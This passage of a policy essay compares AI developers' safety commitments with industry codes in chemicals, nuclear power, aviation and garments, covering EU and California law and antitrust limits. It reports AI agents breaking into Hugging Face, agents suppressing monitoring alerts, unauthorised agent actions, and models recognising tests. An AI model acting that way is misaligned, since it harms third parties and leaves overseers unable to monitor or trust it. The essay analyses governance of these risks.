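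The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing and following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act's duties still apply to both. The code asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. These developers must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, but they don't have to publish it.

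Maximum fines are much larger under the European law than in the United States. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with $20 billion of yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty helps because a developer can't avoid the auditor by leaving a voluntary scheme. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and many of their readings were false.

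California has meanwhile used older laws against a developer. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is also seeking $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

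The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta says there have been 80 known incidents. If the court counted each as one violation, the total would be $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, so a million misled users could bring the total to $2.5 billion.

Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, companies could face penalties for breaking public promises that no AI law requires them to make. Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar fear about their industry's 1979 statement of principles. A win might lead developers to keep their promises, but it might also lead them to make fewer. Compulsory frameworks like California's reduce that risk, because a developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing.

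OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

### What developers can do to one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance and funds safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models, which could help one company fix a flaw that another has found.

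The Forum doesn't inspect or fine its members. They share a reputation, but they have not given the Forum a power like INPO's to score a plant and confront its chief executive with the result. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was a member when the agreement was announced, so the Forum could not have expelled them.

Suppliers may have more influence than fellow members. Developers need chips, mostly from Nvidia, and many rent computing capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A supplier could require an outside audit before it sold computing power, just as chemical makers audited their distributors. But it would lose revenue by refusing sales, and some of these suppliers compete with their customers or own shares in them.

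If several suppliers agreed to refuse to supply a developer, they would face the same problem in competition law as Brazil's soy traders. American law is even stricter about agreements between competitors to slow down. Courts usually treat a deal to restrict output as illegal without considering its benefits, and a promise by several developers to delay their next models could look like such a deal. Customers who paid more as a result could sue for three times their losses.

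A safety motive would not necessarily protect the developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition. The society could have adopted safety rules, but it could not ban price competition on the ground that such competition was dangerous.

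Government approval may not protect firms either unless it has a basis in law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about the scheme. The court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

Public statements also carry some risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using an investor call to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. Dario Amodei has called for AI developers to slow down together, and Altman agreed. They were discussing safety rather than prices, and Amodei's proposal included cooperation with governments, so the comparison with Valassis is loose. Still, it explains why company lawyers might worry about such exchanges.

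A company can legally pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and competitors can generally share safety research and publish recommended tests. It is less clear whether competitors could legally agree not to release models until they pass certain tests. A court would probably weigh the agreement's benefits against its effect on competition, including whether large developers had designed the tests to keep out small ones. Developers could agree to an industry-wide pause only if Congress granted an exemption. Otherwise, a regulator with the legal power would have to order it.

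### Copying aviation and nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) look to aviation and nuclear power for lessons about AI. Companies in both industries share information about mistakes even though many of them compete, partly because an accident at one can frighten the public away from the others.

Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes names before passing on what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't punish an accidental breach if the person reported it within ten days. People speak more freely because they aren't reporting to the agency that can punish them.

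AI developers have no such separation at the federal level. The Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman jointly heads, tells them to report incidents, while the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer that discovers an embarrassing incident may therefore hesitate to report it. But protecting companies from punishment would make it harder for someone like Bonta to act when they have been careless. Aviation handles this by excluding deliberate breaches and accidents from the protection.

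Joint aviation safety work went beyond collecting reports. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the risk of death on American airline flights by 80% in ten years. The team reported an 83% cut but had no comparison group, and aircraft and training were improving anyway, so its own contribution is uncertain.

The nuclear model would add inspections. Experienced people from several developers would spend weeks at a rival company, watch how it trains and monitors its models, and report to its chief executive. Warnings would go to every member. There are so few leading developers that all their chief executives could meet and see one another's scores, as the utilities' chief executives do.

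The analogy with INPO is weakest on inspectors' access to competitors' secrets. Most of the utilities that founded INPO had local monopolies, but AI developers compete directly, and an inspector from Google who saw how Anthropic trains its models could learn something worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators partly avoid this problem, which may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI chose them over each other's staff, but they don't have the same experience of running a leading AI company.

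INPO's inspectors also knew what good practice looked like, because the Navy had run reactors for decades. AI developers have no comparable body of tested practice. A common inspection might spread one company's untested method to all the others, and every company would then miss any kind of misbehaviour that the method missed.

The AI industry also lacks the outside pressure that made INPO effective. INPO could not fix the Peach Bottom nuclear plant until the federal regulator closed it. No American agency grants AI models a continuing licence that it can withdraw, and no mutual insurer reads evaluators' reports before setting premiums. The oil industry copied INPO after Deepwater Horizon without these pressures, and its version was weaker.

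Insurance may be starting to develop as a check on AI. Desai describes a certificate for AI agents offered by an accountants' association and AIUC, a start-up that insures agents. The certificate requires technical retesting every quarter. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand honest tests. But this arrangement covers products that businesses use, not the larger dangers that arise while a developer trains a model.

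### AI and the older codes side by side

The codes differ most clearly in whether anyone can measure success, and in whether the person measuring it depends on the company under inspection.

| Code | Measurable outcome | Who checks | Who pays the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions, serious accidents | Members themselves; outside certifiers from 2005 | The member |
| ISO 14001 | Emissions, though certificates cover only management | Outside auditor | The plant |
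| Sustainable Slopes (ski resorts) | Water and energy use | Nobody | Nobody |
| Medicine marketing codes | Accuracy of each advertisement | Industry panel in Britain, physician examiner in Sweden | Drug companies, partly through charges for breaches |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Shutdowns, radiation doses, output | INPO's staff and people from other plants | All members, through dues |
| Bangladesh Accord | Repairs completed by a deadline | Independent engineers | Brands, in proportion to what they buy |
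| Soy moratorium | Forest cleared after a fixed date | Working group with satellite maps | The working group, which commissioned the maps |
| AI developers | Incidents and test results; no agreed measure of catastrophic risk | Developers, with evaluators at some companies | The developer for a hired auditor; METR has said it takes no payment |

AI differs most from the soy moratorium in measurement. A satellite image shows whether a field was forest in 2008, but nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will cause a disaster. Developers have to infer it from tests, and a good result may be misleading because, as Apollo points out, models can recognise a test.

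Smaller failures are easier to count. Suppose one developer records 40 unauthorised actions in a million hours of work by its agents, and another records 10 in 100,000 hours. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 4 per 100,000 hours compared with 10. A raw total such as Bonta's 80 doesn't allow this comparison. Even the rate would favour a company that monitored its agents badly and missed most of their unauthorised actions, so an evaluator would also have to test the monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, so the problem is more than theoretical.

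AI developers could cheaply fix a weakness in how their auditors are paid. The Accord's brands and INPO's members paid into common funds, so no single factory or plant could threaten to withhold a fee. The signatories of the White House accord could likewise pay for a pool of auditors and let an outside body assign them, but under the December dates each company hires its own.

| Code | Strongest penalty | State backing | Firms | What one firm's failure costs the others |
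|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Loss of membership, though the association reported expelling nobody | Ordinary pollution and safety law | About 180 in 2000 | Reputation |
| ISO 14001 | Loss of the certificate | Ordinary pollution law | Open to any firm | A less trusted certificate |
| Sustainable Slopes | None | Federal agencies endorsed it | More than 200 resorts | Reputation |
| Medicine marketing codes | Suspension or expulsion | Regulators can take over; many breaches are also illegal | Dozens | Reputation, and possibly self-regulation itself |
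| INPO | Dearer insurance; report to the federal regulator | Regulator can close a plant | 22 | Up to about $166 million per reactor, and possibly the industry's future |
| Bangladesh Accord | Loss of all signatories' orders for a factory; arbitration against a brand | Courts can enforce arbitration awards | 300 brands | Reputation |
| Soy moratorium | Buyers of 90% of the crop refuse it | Government satellites and land register; some states later opposed it | About 30 companies | Boycotts and reputation |
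| AI developers | None under the accord; fines under state and EU law | California, New York and the EU; Illinois from 2028 | Six signatories | Reputation and possible new laws, but no shared bill |

The small number of AI developers is an advantage, because each has a lot to gain from a better reputation and can easily see whether the others have published a report or hired an auditor. That fits Olson's account of why codes survive. But only six developers have signed the accord. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers can release models without meeting its terms, and a user who finds a signatory too cautious can switch to one of them.

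Penalties are harder to compare because the AI accord and the laws work separately. Breaking the accord carries no direct penalty, while the European fine could exceed any penalty that the British and Swedish drug bodies can impose. The Bangladesh Accord combined voluntary promises with legal enforcement by letting unions take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration. In AI, SB 53 comes closest to this, but its fine is small and the developer writes the promises.

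AI differs most from nuclear power in that reactor owners share the cost of an accident and AI developers do not. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google owed Hugging Face nothing, and California sued only OpenAI. Other developers may still suffer if the public turns against AI or legislators write stricter laws, but that harm is uncertain and would affect careful and careless companies alike. A shared liability fund would give each developer a direct financial reason to find out how the others train and monitor their models.
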